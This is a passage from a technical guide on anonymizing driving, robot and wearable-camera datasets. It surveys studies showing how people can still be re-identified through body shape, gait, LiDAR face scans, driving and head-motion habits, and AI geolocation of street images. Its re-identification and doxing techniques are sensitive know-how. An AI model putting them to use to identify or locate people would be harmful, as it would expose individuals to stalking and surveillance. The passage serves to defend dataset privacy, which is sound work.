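Synthetic faces also make checking harder, because a reviewer can't easily tell a replaced face from one the software missed. An attacker has the same difficulty, but the missed person's real face is still in the video. Wei and colleagues add that a replacement shouldn't match anybody else's face, because it could make it look as if an uninvolved person was at the scene.

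Computing time is another drawback. FM-Anonymize takes about three seconds per frame for masking and another four for generation. Masking alone would occupy one graphics card for about 124 years on the 1.3 billion frames in NVIDIA's dataset. A fill is the better default, with synthetic faces for clips where head direction matters.

### Windows, vans and unusual plates

Drivers and passengers are easy to miss because reflections in the glass partly hide them. Buettner and colleagues reduced the number of missed faces in their own images from 20 to 10 by also blurring vehicle windows. A reflection, for example in a polished car door, can also show a face or plate that the software has masked elsewhere. FM-Anonymize finds faces in mirrors only when they are large enough. This is a particular problem for robots and head cameras in homes, where a small mirror may show the operator or wearer.

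Number plates vary by country. In Germany, mopeds and e-scooters carry small insurance plates, a bike rack or trailer repeats the car's plate, and caravans and tractors have their own plates. Some US states don't require a front plate. The researchers added prompts for these vehicles and attachments, which protected two more plates on their German images and no more on PP4AV. Searching enlarged pictures of each vehicle helped far more, raising the share of protected plates on their own images from 81.5% to 93.4%.

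Covering the number plate also does little to protect a self-employed plumber whose name and phone number are painted on the van. Taxi and fleet numbers can identify a driver too. FM-Anonymize already finds company names on vans when given the prompt "text", and because it would search only the vehicles, street signs would stay legible. Footage recorded indoors or at work can show ID cards, which Weerasinghe and colleagues blurred by hand, and credit cards, which reviewers for *Ego4D* looked for. Before choosing software, a developer should list which of these details to mask in each country and setting, and include examples of all of them in the sample used to measure recall.

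## Hide bodies, gait and three-dimensional shape

After software has covered every face and plate in a clip, the woman with the red coat and the crutch is still visible, as are her height, build and walk. Recognition software can often identify a person from such features. In *ReGenHuman*, Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (2026) blurred only the faces in 500 video sequences of pedestrians and used a program to look for the same people in untreated recordings. Its best match was correct every time when people wore the same clothes in both recordings, and 86.6% of the time when they had changed clothes.

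### How software recognizes a body

A program for *person re-identification* cuts each person out of the picture and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Developers train it to give pictures of the same person more similar embeddings than pictures of different people. The program uses the closeness of two embeddings as the similarity score.

The features the program uses to recognize people depend on its training. If each person wears the same outfit in every training picture, the color and pattern of their clothes are the easiest way to tell them apart. A *clothes-changing* recognizer is trained to ignore clothing, so it has to use body shape, hair and any visible face.

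A *gait recognizer* needs a sequence of frames. It usually reduces the person to a silhouette and learns how the outline changes as they move, which reflects stride, posture and proportions. Clothes still matter, because a long coat changes the outline. *Walking Further* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change of clothing cut a silhouette program's rank-1 rate from 81.3% to 49.6% on a benchmark recorded at 8 to 12 meters. The rate for a program that used LiDAR points fell less, from 94.2% to 79.7%.

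Public driving data can be used to train person re-identification models. Faces in *nuScenes* are masked, but *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models* (2020) turned it into a re-identification dataset by cropping an image of every labeled pedestrian who was more than 60% visible and using the dataset's tracking codes as identities. Each scene lasts only 20 seconds, so the codes don't connect a pedestrian's appearances on different days.

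Some clues, such as a red coat, are easy to put into words, and a neighbor can use such a description without any software. *Following the Clues* (Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues, 2025) used a model that describes pictures in text to find these clues, which improved matching on a dataset that the program had not trained on.

| Cue | How long it usually lasts | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
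| Clothes and bags | A day, or years for a favorite coat | Another recording from that day, or a memory of it |
| Hair, height and build | Months or years | Reference pictures of a short list of people, or personal acquaintance |
| Gait | Months or years, barring injuries and heavy loads | A few seconds of the known person walking, and gait software |
| Shape of the face in LiDAR | Years | Ordinary photos and a scan from very close up |

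A data broker needs the lasting cues to connect recordings from different months, but a stalker who saw the woman leave home that morning can recognize her by her coat alone. Her crutch makes her conspicuous while she uses it, but it also changes her walk, so a gait reference from last year may no longer match. In a factory where everyone wears the same overalls, clothing hardly helps to tell workers apart, though it may show who employs them.

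### Replace the whole person

Masking the whole body instead of only the face doesn't necessarily prevent recognition. When Sun and colleagues pixelated whole bodies, the program still found 100% of people in the same clothes and 84.8% in different ones. A heavy blur reduced these rates to 50% and 40%. Filling the body with black reduced them to 7.6% and 17.4%, but also removed most of what a model could learn from the person.

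Newer tools instead replace each person with an artificial one who does the same thing in the same place. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, built one called MOSAIC, which works in three stages:

1. SAM 3, the model that FM-Anonymize also uses, outlines everything that looks like a person. A second model discards shadows and people in paintings but keeps doubtful cases.
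2. A model notes the person's apparent gender, age group, build, skin tone and clothing, and the software chooses a different value for each.
3. The software grays out the person in every frame, and a video generator fills the gap across the whole clip at once, so that the new person doesn't change from frame to frame.

The generator receives the person's outline but none of their original pixels. The text description of the scene also occasionally includes a detail of their appearance.

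The researchers tested the result on 50 clips from OpenHumanVid, a collection of videos of people. They counted each clip as one identity, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. The attacker has untreated pictures from the first 40% of a clip and searches the last 40% of every anonymized clip for the same person. The known pictures are the probes and the anonymized clips form the gallery, the reverse of the bakery example. Leaving out the middle of each clip prevents the attacker from matching two pictures of the same instant, which is much easier because the pose and background are identical. In the team's own museum footage, an appearance program matched 100% of untreated people when the pictures came from the same instant but only 29.4% when they came from different moments.

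The researchers ran separate attackers for face, gait, appearance, and body features that stay the same when a person changes clothes. They also measured how closely the anonymized person's joints matched the original pose, with 1 as a perfect match. DeepPrivacy2, a 2023 tool by Hukkelås and Lindseth, can replace either the face or the whole body.

| Treatment | Appearance | Clothes-changing | Face | Gait | Pose similarity |
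|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 83.0% | – |
| DeepPrivacy2, face only | 97.5% | 95.2% | 22.4% | 76.6% | 0.91 |
| Blur, whole body | 78.7% | 85.1% | 68.2% | 61.7% | 0.63 |
| Gray fill, whole body | 6.1% | 8.9% | 4.1% | 21.3% | 0.29 |
| DeepPrivacy2, whole body | 33.1% | 30.1% | 4.9% | 74.5% | 0.88 |
| ReGenHuman | 63.8% | 80.8% | 26.3% | 70.2% | 0.88 |
| MOSAIC | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% | 0.54 |

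Replacing only the face made practically no difference to the programs that analyze the body. MOSAIC reduced all four rates by about half or more, but the appearance match rate was still 24.5%, about 12 times chance. That figure is imprecise because the test used only 50 clips, and the reported 95% interval runs from 14.8% to 35.2%. The gray fill may be less effective than its results suggest, because the person detector found people in only eight of the grayed-out clips and the test counted every undetected person as a failed attack. Someone could still mark the gray shapes by hand and try to match them.

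Both halves of each test come from the same clip, with the same clothes, light and camera, so the results don't show how well these attackers would recognize somebody the next day. Chen and colleagues also used ready-made recognition programs, and an attacker who retrained one on MOSAIC's output might do better.

### Two results for the same tool

Sun and colleagues report much better protection from their own tool, ReGenHuman. It gives a video generator a stick-figure skeleton of the person, the surrounding scene and a text caption, but no pixels of the original person. In their test, a recognizer designed to identify people despite a change of clothes identified 1.4% of those who had changed. Chen and colleagues tested ReGenHuman against their own competing tool, and a similar recognizer identified 80.8% of people in ReGenHuman's output.

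The tests differ in ways that could explain part of this gap. Each OpenHumanVid clip has its own setting, and the rectangle cut out around a person includes some of that background, which ReGenHuman leaves unchanged. But MOSAIC also preserves the background, and the recognizer found only 19.5% of the people it altered. The caption is another likely cause. If it mentions "a young woman", ReGenHuman generates a young woman, whereas MOSAIC is instructed to generate someone different. When Chen and colleagues gave MOSAIC the person's real attributes on the museum footage, the clothes-changing attacker's rate rose from 16.4% to 24.4%.

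The new person may still be recognizable even if none of the original pixels remain, because the caption, outline and pose all carry information about the original person.

Replacement also takes far more computing than masking. MOSAIC took a median of 409 seconds on a data-center graphics card to generate each museum clip of up to 81 frames and 832 by 480 pixels. At that speed, one card would take about 208 years to process the 1.3 billion frames in NVIDIA's driving dataset.

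### Why a new body keeps the old walk

Gait is a sequence of poses, so a tool that copies the position of every joint in every frame also copies stride length, arm swing and any limp. In the table, DeepPrivacy2 and ReGenHuman preserve pose well, and the gait attacker still succeeds against them more than 70% of the time. MOSAIC gives its generator only the outline, and much of its advantage against the gait attacker may come from reproducing movement less faithfully. Even a gray shape has a moving outline, which programs that recognize gait from silhouettes use.

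These gait rates should be interpreted with some caution, because a silhouette also reflects posture and camera framing, which may stay the same throughout a clip. *StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that also draws a new person over the original's skeleton. On MARS, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, it reduced a gait program's rank-1 rate from 24.7% to 13.0%, compared with 15.0% for DeepPrivacy2. The rate fell similarly, from 22.4% to 12.8%, for a version of the program trained on different data.

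The rate on the untreated videos was already low, probably in part because neither version had trained on MARS. Replacement roughly halved the success of a mediocre attacker, and a better one might recover more. The 13.0% also isn't comparable with MOSAIC's 42.6%, because the footage and galleries differ.

StablePrivacy also preserves some coarse appearance, such as the type and color of clothing, because this makes the video more useful for training. The woman's replacement might therefore still wear a red coat. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that such details identify only people who stand out in the dataset, but those people most need protection.

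Sun and colleagues propose altering the sequence of poses and the silhouette as well. But a self-driving car may need those movements to predict whether a pedestrian is about to step off the curb. A developer whose model only has to detect people could alter their gait much more freely. None of these tools changes the movement of someone wearing the camera, which shows in how the picture moves.

### Bodies in LiDAR

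LiDAR leaves out color and texture, which removes much of what a program uses to recognize people by appearance. But it measures height, build and movement directly, and it works in the dark. Developers still sometimes treat it as a way to avoid these privacy problems. *Mixed Signals* (Luo, Dao and colleagues, 2025), which published 45,100 point clouds from three vehicles and a roadside unit at an intersection in Sydney, describes point clouds as offering "the advantage of not capturing identifiable information like faces or license plates". But the dataset gives each pedestrian a tracking code, so an attacker doesn't have to work out which scans belong to the same person.

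Researchers have built software that recognizes people from LiDAR scans. *CALM-Net* (2025) describes one such system, ReID3D, which was trained on simulated scans of 600 people and real outdoor scans of 320. *Object Re-Identification from Point Clouds* (2023) found that, in driving datasets, matching objects from LiDAR approaches the accuracy of matching them from images when there are enough points.

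Lu and colleagues tested how distance affects this. A mobile robot with a 128-beam LiDAR and a camera recorded 101 people walking outdoors at 10 to 50 meters. The team trained the software on 50 people and tested it on the other 51, using daytime recordings at 10 meters as the gallery. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The table gives rank-1 rates for the best LiDAR-only program, a program that used only camera silhouettes, and the team's own program, which combines color images with LiDAR.

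| Data used | Day, 20 m | Day, 50 m | Night, 20 m | Night, 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 32.1% | 12.6% | 23.1% | 11.2% |
| Camera silhouettes | 67.9% | 33.8% | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Color images and LiDAR | 88.5% | 74.4% | 38.2% | 17.1% |

Faces in the color images were blurred, so the high combined rates don't depend on recognizable faces. They may depend partly on clothing, which the images still show. LiDAR alone does much worse, but its 32.1% rate at 20 meters is still 16 times chance. Cars routinely observe pedestrians at that distance. The night figures are less certain because only 11 of the 51 test subjects had night recordings.

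Leaving out the camera images therefore makes recognition much harder, though less so for an attacker who can narrow the gallery to one street.

### Faces in LiDAR

LiDAR can also capture the shape of a face if the person is close enough. In *Face in the Beam*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to match scans from a RoboSense M1P, a LiDAR made for cars, to ordinary photographs. An attacker using this approach doesn't need a collection of LiDAR face scans.

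Their software turns the points on the face into a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. One neural network fills the gaps in this image, and another computes an embedding that can be compared with those of photographs. To get enough training data, the researchers reconstructed three-dimensional faces from photographs and simulated how the M1P's beams would strike them.

The paper's headline results are a rank-1 rate of up to 30.5% and a success rate up to 156 times chance. The 156-fold figure comes from simulated scans, with a gallery of 500 people and no test subjects in the training data. Chance in that gallery is 0.2%, and 156 times that is about 31%, so the 30.5% rate probably comes from the same test. Reaching that rate required combining several scans of each person. A single simulated scan gave about 21%.

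The researchers also scanned 18 real people from 0.6 to 1.0 meters away, ten of whom were not in the training data. They searched for these ten in a gallery of about 500 people, which combined their photographs with those of the simulated identities. The paper reports that the right person was among the top ten candidates for about 23% of the scans, although its results for the individual subjects average 28%. Chance is about 2%. Two people were in the top ten for every scan of them, and five were never in it.

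These results don't extend to most pedestrians in ordinary traffic. Yang and colleagues estimate that the M1P records about 3,000 points on a face one meter away. The number of points falls roughly with the square of the distance, so at 10 meters it would be

$$\frac{3000}{10^2} = 30.$$

The sparsest simulated scans the researchers tested had 1,000 points, which corresponds to about 1.7 meters by the same rule. They also marked the eyes and other reference points on the real faces by hand. They caution that movement and obstructions in traffic would reduce the number of usable points.

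The attack is more realistic against someone who leans toward the window of a stopped car or stands next to a delivery robot. Finer sensors will extend its range, since halving the angle between the beams gives the same number of points at twice the distance. Home robots already work close to people, and the depth cameras on some of them record faces much more densely than the M1P.

Yang and colleagues recommend filtering out the face region, limiting how long companies keep raw scans, and auditing access to them. Deleting the points on nearby heads should have little effect on a driving model's performance, because the rest of the body still shows where the person is. But it wouldn't hide build or gait. The developer can replace pedestrians with boxes of standard size if the model needs only their positions, but not if it has to learn from the real points what pedestrians look like in LiDAR.

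### What altered people cost a trained model

In 2023, Hukkelås and Lindseth examined whether anonymized images make worse training data. Sun and colleagues cite that work to support the claim that results get much worse once faces, skin and clothing are hidden. Replacement is meant to avoid this loss, but newer measurements show that it only partly does.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained models on videos treated with StablePrivacy and tested them on untreated ones. This is the relevant test for a car or robot, which will encounter real people. One task was to recognize 101 kinds of action. The other was to find, outline and follow objects in a video, scored by average precision, where higher is better.

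| Task | Trained on originals | Trained on replaced people |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, whole picture | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| Actions, background removed | 64.1% | 58.0% |
| Objects of all kinds | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| People only | 44.2 | 34.8 |

The score for people fell by about a fifth. The loss for objects of all kinds looks negligible, but only 647 of the 3,471 training videos contained people. The action results follow the same pattern. A model can often guess the sport from the playing field, and the loss grew when the researchers removed the background. Neither dataset consists of driving footage, so the figures can't be used to predict how many pedestrians a car would miss, but they show why a developer should measure the effect on people separately.

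More realistic images don't necessarily make better training data. On a small set of videos with one person each, a newer generator produced sharper people than StablePrivacy, but a model trained on the newer generator's output recognized 32.4% of actions, compared with 35.5% for one trained on StablePrivacy's output and 37.8% for one trained on the original videos.

Sun and colleagues instead measured how well an existing model could answer questions about treated clips. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.4% with ReGenHuman, but to 73.5% when they blacked out the people. In medical videos it fell from 90.5% to 85.2% with ReGenHuman. The generator also made mistakes that don't show up in an average, such as showing a nurse putting on a mask while already wearing one. A robot trained on such a clip could learn a physically impossible movement.

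Before treating a whole archive, a developer can train one model on a sample of the originals and another on the replaced version of the same sample, then test both on real footage. The test should include children, wheelchair users and others who are rare in the data, since a generator may turn them into more typical pedestrians. Removing the woman's crutch, for example, leaves the model with one fewer example of someone who needs longer to cross the road, but her neighbors may still recognize her if it stays.

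## Check motion signals from drivers, camera wearers and robot operators

Masking faces and bodies doesn't change the motion signals of drivers, camera wearers and robot operators. These signals can identify someone because much of human movement is habit. For example, a driver may tend to brake late at red lights, and a worker may turn her whole head toward a tool before reaching for it. Each of these habits is common, but a few minutes of recording contain many of them, and the combination can single out one person, as quasi-identifiers do.

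### Drivers in the same car

Researchers have been telling drivers apart this way for at least ten years. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (Kidmose, Kidmose and Zou, 2025) describes a 2016 experiment in which Enev and colleagues recorded 15 people driving the same 2009 sedan, first in a parking lot and then on a 50-mile loop around Seattle. Their programs compared the drivers two at a time, using 16 signals such as brake pedal position, steering angle and sideways acceleration. With all the signals and 90% of the data, the programs told all 15 drivers apart without error.

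Recording data less often is a weak defense against identifying drivers. In a later London experiment with 19 drivers, a program used ten seconds of readings, taken once a second, to separate three authorized drivers from the other 16 with 99.7% accuracy.

Everyone in these two experiments drove the same car on the same route, which makes drivers easier to compare than in ordinary traffic. Lestyán and colleagues had less success when they extracted four signals from an Opel Astra's raw CAN traffic and tried to tell five drivers apart, two at a time, with an average precision of 77%. None of these tests shows how well drivers can be told apart when hundreds of people drive their own cars on their own roads.

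### Drivers on their own roads

*DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) collected recordings of that kind from 465 drivers in 115 vehicle models. A device on the windshield recorded the road ahead and the car's signals ten times a second. The researchers removed every stretch in which the car drove itself, leaving 975 hours of human driving.

They trained a neural network on 212 of the drivers to give similar embeddings to one-minute stretches of driving by the same person. They then tested it on drivers who weren't in the training data, using five minutes of each person's driving as a reference to match against minutes from that person's other trips. The AUROC was 0.935, and the right driver ranked first among 80 candidates 44% of the time, compared with 1.25% for a random guess.

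This attack needs little computing power. The researchers trained their networks on a single consumer graphics card, and their code is public. However, the attack requires a purpose-built program, since general language models given the same signals as text reached an AUROC of only about 0.60.

A match like this could depend on the car or the road as much as on the driver, so the researchers built 14,868 pairs of one-minute stretches with the same vehicle model, the same type of driving, similar speeds and, in car-following, a similar gap to the car ahead. On these pairs, the network's AUROC fell to 0.811. The AUROC for simple statistics about each driver's speed, braking and so on fell from 0.707 to 0.550, which is close to guessing. The network had therefore learned something about individual drivers that the simple statistics did not capture.

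Most people in the dataset drove only one car, so the network might still have identified the car or its recording device. Seven drivers had enough data from two or more car models to check this. The AUROC was 0.750 when the reference and the probe came from different cars and 0.816 when they came from the same one. These figures are rough because they come from only seven people, but a driver's habits seem to carry over to another car.

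The matched result is useful for studying driving style. For privacy, the unmatched 0.935 is at least as relevant, because an attacker who links two trips has succeeded whether the clue came from the driver's use of the pedals or the car's suspension.

### Embeddings instead of video

Wang and colleagues also tried to identify the drivers from the forward video alone, which shows the road, not the driver. The table compares AUROC for the two kinds of data.

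| Data used | All unseen drivers | Same car model | Same car model and driving conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving signals | 0.935 | 0.887 | 0.811 |
| Forward video | 0.937 | 0.962 | 0.675 |

Among drivers of the same car model, the signals became less useful for identifying the driver, because differences between cars no longer helped, but the video became more useful. The researchers think this is because each driver still drives in different places, so the program recognizes the route to work rather than the driving. In support of this, the video's embeddings predicted the route at 347 times chance, and the video result dropped sharply once the pairs had similar road conditions. The signals also predicted the route, at 197 times chance, although they contain no coordinates, probably because a road's bends and stops produce a distinct pattern in the speed and steering.

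A common privacy measure is to publish embeddings and withhold the video. This hides the picture from a casual viewer, but matching programs compare the embeddings directly. An embedding detailed enough to be useful for understanding a street scene will often be detailed enough to show that two clips come from the same street.

Wang and colleagues release their data in two tiers. Anyone can download the driving signals, the video embeddings and the code. The signals come without coordinates or vehicle identification numbers, and a scrambled code replaces each driver's identifier. Researchers must sign an agreement to get the video, which has faces and plates blurred. The agreement restricts the video to research use and forbids re-identification.

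The second tier protects whatever the embeddings leave out, such as the exact look of a pedestrian. It does little against the route matching, because the researchers report that the public tier alone is enough to reproduce every number in their paper, including the 0.937 and the 0.962. The embeddings also come from models anyone can use, such as DINOv2. A neighbor could film his own street, compute embeddings with the same model and search the public files for similar ones without signing anything.

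A developer who wants to publish embeddings should test whether people can be identified from the embeddings themselves. If they can, the embeddings need the same access restrictions as the video.

### Does the attacker need a database?

Kidmose and colleagues published raw CAN data from 16 drivers in four vehicles and argue that the risk to the drivers is negligible. Driving patterns contain no names, so an attacker would need a comprehensive database of drivers and their habits to identify anyone. They write that somebody with such a database "would not need our dataset to de-anonymize our drivers". They give the example of carmakers, which already collect far more about their customers than the dataset contains.

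The argument is right about strangers. A person who downloads the files and has nothing to compare them with can't turn a braking pattern into a name. Even a large database wouldn't make this easy. At the setting where DriveDNA's best network makes both kinds of error equally often, it wrongly accepts 12.7% of other drivers. Someone who compared one minute of driving with 10,000 named customers would get about

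$$0.127 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}270$$

false matches. Longer recordings would reduce that number, but driving signals alone are a poor way to find one person in a whole country.

But many potential attackers start with a much shorter list of candidates. An employer may have named records for 30 delivery drivers, and a rental company knows who had the car that day. Insurers also have reference data. Kidmose and colleagues describe a State Farm app that tracks customers' braking, acceleration, speeding and phone use in return for a discount. Databases like these can also leak, as Volkswagen's did.

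The attacker doesn't need a comprehensive database either. Five minutes of data per person were enough in DriveDNA, and someone interested in a single person needs a reference for that person only. A jealous husband could record one from the family car. US law requires the diagnostic port to be within arm's reach of the driver's seat, and the cheapest adapter the researchers found good enough for their own work cost $69. They note that decoding a car's raw signals takes considerable effort, but also list several automated tools for it.

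The argument is weakest in assuming that a database holder would learn nothing new. An insurer may know how a customer drives her own car but nothing about her trips in her brother's. If it uses its database to identify her in a research dataset that includes those trips, it learns about them, including the near misses.

Even without names, linking can add locations to a dataset that left them out. Suppose one company publishes pedal and steering signals for a driver coded D31, without locations, and another publishes speeds and locations for a driver coded F208. If a program shows that they are the same person, F208's locations also reveal where D31 lives and works. Thees and colleagues' experiment with AI agents showed how this information can then lead to a name. DriveDNA's test compared recordings from one type of device, so matching across companies would probably work less well, but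 it would still count against the data under the EDPB's No Linkage criterion.

The documentation can also identify participants. Kidmose and colleagues left out the exact starting points of their fixed routes, but they name the main route's destination, a church to which several volunteers regularly drove. They also give the Sunday departure time and the car models. A member of the congregation might work out who took part without any driving database. The researchers did warn their volunteers that outsiders might identify them, and some chose not to appear in the acknowledgments. That makes the release easier to defend on grounds of consent, but it doesn't make the data anonymous.

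### What a head camera reveals about its wearer

A head camera films its wearer's hands and moves with the wearer's head, even though it points away from the wearer. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such video reveals about the wearer. It used clips of skilled activities such as cooking, and a separate set that people had filmed in their own homes. Other cameras had filmed the same people from the outside.

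Researchers trained existing video models to match clips of the same camera wearer and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. The best model's top match for a first-person clip was another clip by the same wearer 81% of the time. It found the wearer in footage from the outside cameras 50% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.57% of the time, or about 1 time in 175. On the home videos, which came from a different collection than the training data, the rates were 72% and 45%.

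As with DriveDNA, the attacker has to train a program specifically to identify wearers this well. The paper's abstract suggests that special training isn't needed, but no model without it got above about 7%.

The high rates may also be partly due to the surroundings, not just the wearer's body. The trained models recognized the place where a clip was filmed up to 89% of the time, and the kitchen alone makes it easy to match somebody who filmed several clips there. The outside cameras often showed the same room at the same moment. The results therefore show that clips can be linked, but not how often a program would recognize a baker who had moved to a different bakery.

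Li and colleagues also used models to predict the wearer's gender, race and age group. The labels are based on how people looked to annotators or, for some people, how they described themselves. For the last column, the attacker first used a trained matcher to find outside footage that might show the same person, then combined the predictions from both views.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Best untrained model | With outside footage |
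|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.7% | 73.2% | 79.5% |
| Race | 54.2% | 65.4% | 69.3% |
| Age group | 79.5% | 79.6% | 81.3% |

The model predicted age no better than always guessing the most common age group, as a comparison with the first column shows. Its score for age is high because most people in the data belonged to that group. The gains for gender and race are real but moderate. Outside footage helped even when the matcher picked the wrong person, because that person usually belonged to the same group.

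The researchers found that the models relied especially on the wearer's hands in the picture. This is a problem for robot data, because the robot is supposed to learn from the hands.

### Head and hand tracks

Many robot datasets record movement more directly, as a list of positions or accelerations. Earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues had identified camera wearers by their head motion, but with only about 30 people. The best-known large test is in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair and colleagues, 2023). It used recordings from Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. A headset and two hand controllers tracked each player's movements. After training on five minutes of data per player, the program picked the right person out of more than 50,000 94% of the time from 100 seconds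 of play, and 73% of the time from ten seconds.

This setting favored the attacker because all the players were doing the same thing with similar equipment, and the program had trained on every person it had to choose among. A program has less to compare when a cook chops onions in one clip and scrubs a pan in the next. But robot datasets also contain thousands of people doing the same few tasks, in recordings much longer than ten seconds.

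Human-1M and RoboCap-10k are the closest matches, because both include head and hand tracks. HubEgo-100K has no hand tracks yet, though Amirian and colleagues mention three-dimensional hand poses as a possible later addition. HubEgo-100K does include the acceleration and rotation of the phone on each contributor's head, usually recorded 100 times a second.

Amirian and colleagues removed the sound, locations and device identifiers from their dataset and cut out faces and readable documents. They kept the date, the time of day, the phone model and a code that stays the same across all of a contributor's recordings. An attacker who identifies a contributor in one episode can use the code to find all of that person's other episodes. The phone model also narrows the search for a contributor. The dataset covers 56 models, but a few account for so many of the recorded hours that knowing the model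 helps about as much as it would if there were 16 equally common ones. Knowing the target's phone would therefore typically reduce the 12,227 contributors to several hundred.

The median contributor's 21 minutes are more than four times the reference that DriveDNA needed for a driver. The dataset's paper reports no identification test, so it is unknown whether 21 minutes is enough to recognize a person by their head movements. The program might also recognize the phone by small errors in its sensors, which would be just as useful to an attacker. Until someone runs the test, the cautious assumption is that a person with a named recording of a contributor's head movements could find that contributor.

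### Robot operators

None of the experiments above involved robot operators, so the results apply to them only by analogy. How well the analogy holds depends on what the developer records. If the operator wears a headset and holds two controllers, the raw tracks are the same kind of data that Nair and colleagues used. If the dataset contains only the robot's joint angles, part of the operator's signature may be missing, because the robot has its own arm length and speed limits and its control software smooths out small tremors.

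Robot training data does retain some of the operator's style. Amirian and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which robots learned better from 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator than from 300 by six operators of varying skill. The differences between operators' data are evidently large enough to affect training. That doesn't prove that a program could identify the operator from the data, since differences in skill are much coarser than differences in personal habits.

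A developer can use the DriveDNA procedure to test whether motion signals identify robot operators. The developer takes five minutes of motion from each operator as a reference, then tries to match it to recordings from other days, robots and tasks. If both recordings come from the same shift, a match may reflect the robot's calibration that day instead of the operator's motion. The group to search will usually be small, because a company may have only 20 operators. Their employer can already name them from the shift roster and recording times, so the test matters more for assessing what outsiders or a later employer could learn. For example, a company could use an old public dataset to check how fast a job applicant used to work.

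### What it costs to anonymize motion

Deleting the most revealing signals makes drivers harder to identify but may not prevent it. Wang and colleagues tested such deletions, although they meant the test as a check on missing data. In a single run with all signals, their network ranked the right driver first 33.9% of the time. The rate fell to 20.0% without the steering signals, which is still 16 times chance, and to 22.2% without the pedal signals. Removing any other group, such as speed or the distance to the car ahead, made less difference. An adaptive attacker would retrain the network on the remaining signals, which the researchers didn't do.

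In *Building and Evaluating Anonymizations for Human Motions*, Hanisch (2026) found that recordings of people walking are also hard to anonymize. Simple treatments and combinations of them often left people identifiable even after the data had lost much of their usefulness. This happens because the parts of a moving body depend on each other. If a publisher deletes the arm data, the hips and shoulders still show the rhythm of the arm swing.

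Hanisch then developed a tool called Pantomime, which adds noise to the movement and uses a model of human motion to keep the result physically plausible. It removes most of the identifying information from full-body motion while keeping the data useful. This is the most encouraging result for motion so far, but some people remain recognizable, and the evaluation measured usefulness partly by how natural the movements looked. Natural-looking movement isn't enough to train a robot. One episode of HubEgo-100K shows somebody assembling a watch with tweezers. If the noise moved the hand by a millimeter, the movement would still look natural, but a robot trained on it would learn to miss the screw. Before relying on such a tool, a developer should train a robot on the altered tracks and measure how often it completes the task.

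Deleting the tracks altogether doesn't solve the problem if the video stays, because an attacker can use software to estimate the head and hand movements from the video.

The code that links a person's recordings is much easier to give up. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model predicts a car's motion better when it also receives a sample of the same driver's earlier driving. With their better method, the error fell by only 0.4 to 1.4%. A developer who isn't building a personalized product therefore loses little by giving every clip its own random code. Researchers need to make sure that no person appears in both the training and the test data, but a publisher can split the data for them, as Amirian and colleagues already do on request.

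DriveDNA's network linked separate trips fairly often, even for drivers it hadn't been trained on, so new codes will slow a determined attacker but won't make the clips anonymous. The codes work best when each person contributes only a few short clips. The most active contributor to HubEgo-100K appears in 22 hours of recordings, which gives an attacker hundreds of chances to find two clips that match.

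## Remove clues to place from street and household video

Deleting a clip's coordinates doesn't hide where the camera was if the footage shows it. Finding the street can be enough to find the person, as with the woman with the crutch.

### Matching frames to public street images

Mapillary is a public collection of street photographs with coordinates. An attacker can compute embeddings for a dashcam frame and for each photograph, then look up the coordinates of the closest match. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested this to see whether software could reconstruct roadworks from dashcam videos that lacked GPS data. It compared 227 images of San Francisco roadworks with about 106,000 Mapillary photographs covering some 20 square kilometers of the city. The closest match was within 50 meters of the correct location for 60% of the images, and within 25 meters for 44%.

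Many of the failures came from gaps in the Mapillary collection. Only 79% of the images had a Mapillary photograph within 50 meters, and the program succeeded on 76% of those. It often found the right place despite differences in traffic, light and season. Google Street View covers streets more densely, so the program would probably work at least as well with it.

Video makes matching easier because neighboring frames can confirm or rule out a candidate location. *Trajectory-aware Cross-view Geo-localization with Sequential Observations* (2026) reports that sequences match satellite images much more reliably than single frames. Satellite images also cover streets that nobody has photographed from the ground.

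### What an AI model can infer

The attacker in the San Francisco test already knew the city. An AI model that accepts images can often identify the city from the buildings, signs and plants in the picture.

For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California. They staged many of the photographs to resemble what people post online, such as selfies near a home. They then asked 13 models where each picture was taken, and asked 268 people without special training the same question. The table shows some of the results. The errors cover only the photographs for which the model or person gave a usable answer, while the last column covers all the photographs. California's privacy law treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 564 meters.

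| Who guessed | Usable answers | Median error | Mean error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 37.2 km | 140 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 11 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 15 km | 19.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 30.9 km | 167 km | 7.5% |

An estimate that is typically off by four kilometers won't lead a stalker to a specific home, but it narrows the search to one part of a city. Luo and colleagues also examined the clues that three of the models listed, which often included architecture, vegetation, light, street signs, the design of number plates and the local type of garbage bin. When the researchers blurred such clues, the models could still use others.

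Newer models are better at locating street images. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) tested models on 500 frames from Cityscapes, a dataset filmed from a car in European cities. Gemini 2.5 Flash placed 15.8% of the frames within half a kilometer of their true location, and Gemini 3 Flash placed 41.6%. The table shows how well Gemini 3.1 Pro did after various treatments.

| Treatment | Within 0.5 km | Within 10 km | Within 100 km |
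|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 74.4% | 87.2% |
| Text blurred | 37.6% | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Whole image redrawn by GPT-Image-2 | 17.4% | 38.2% | 50.4% |
| Clues replaced by VeilLens | 14.6% | 36.4% | 52.8% |

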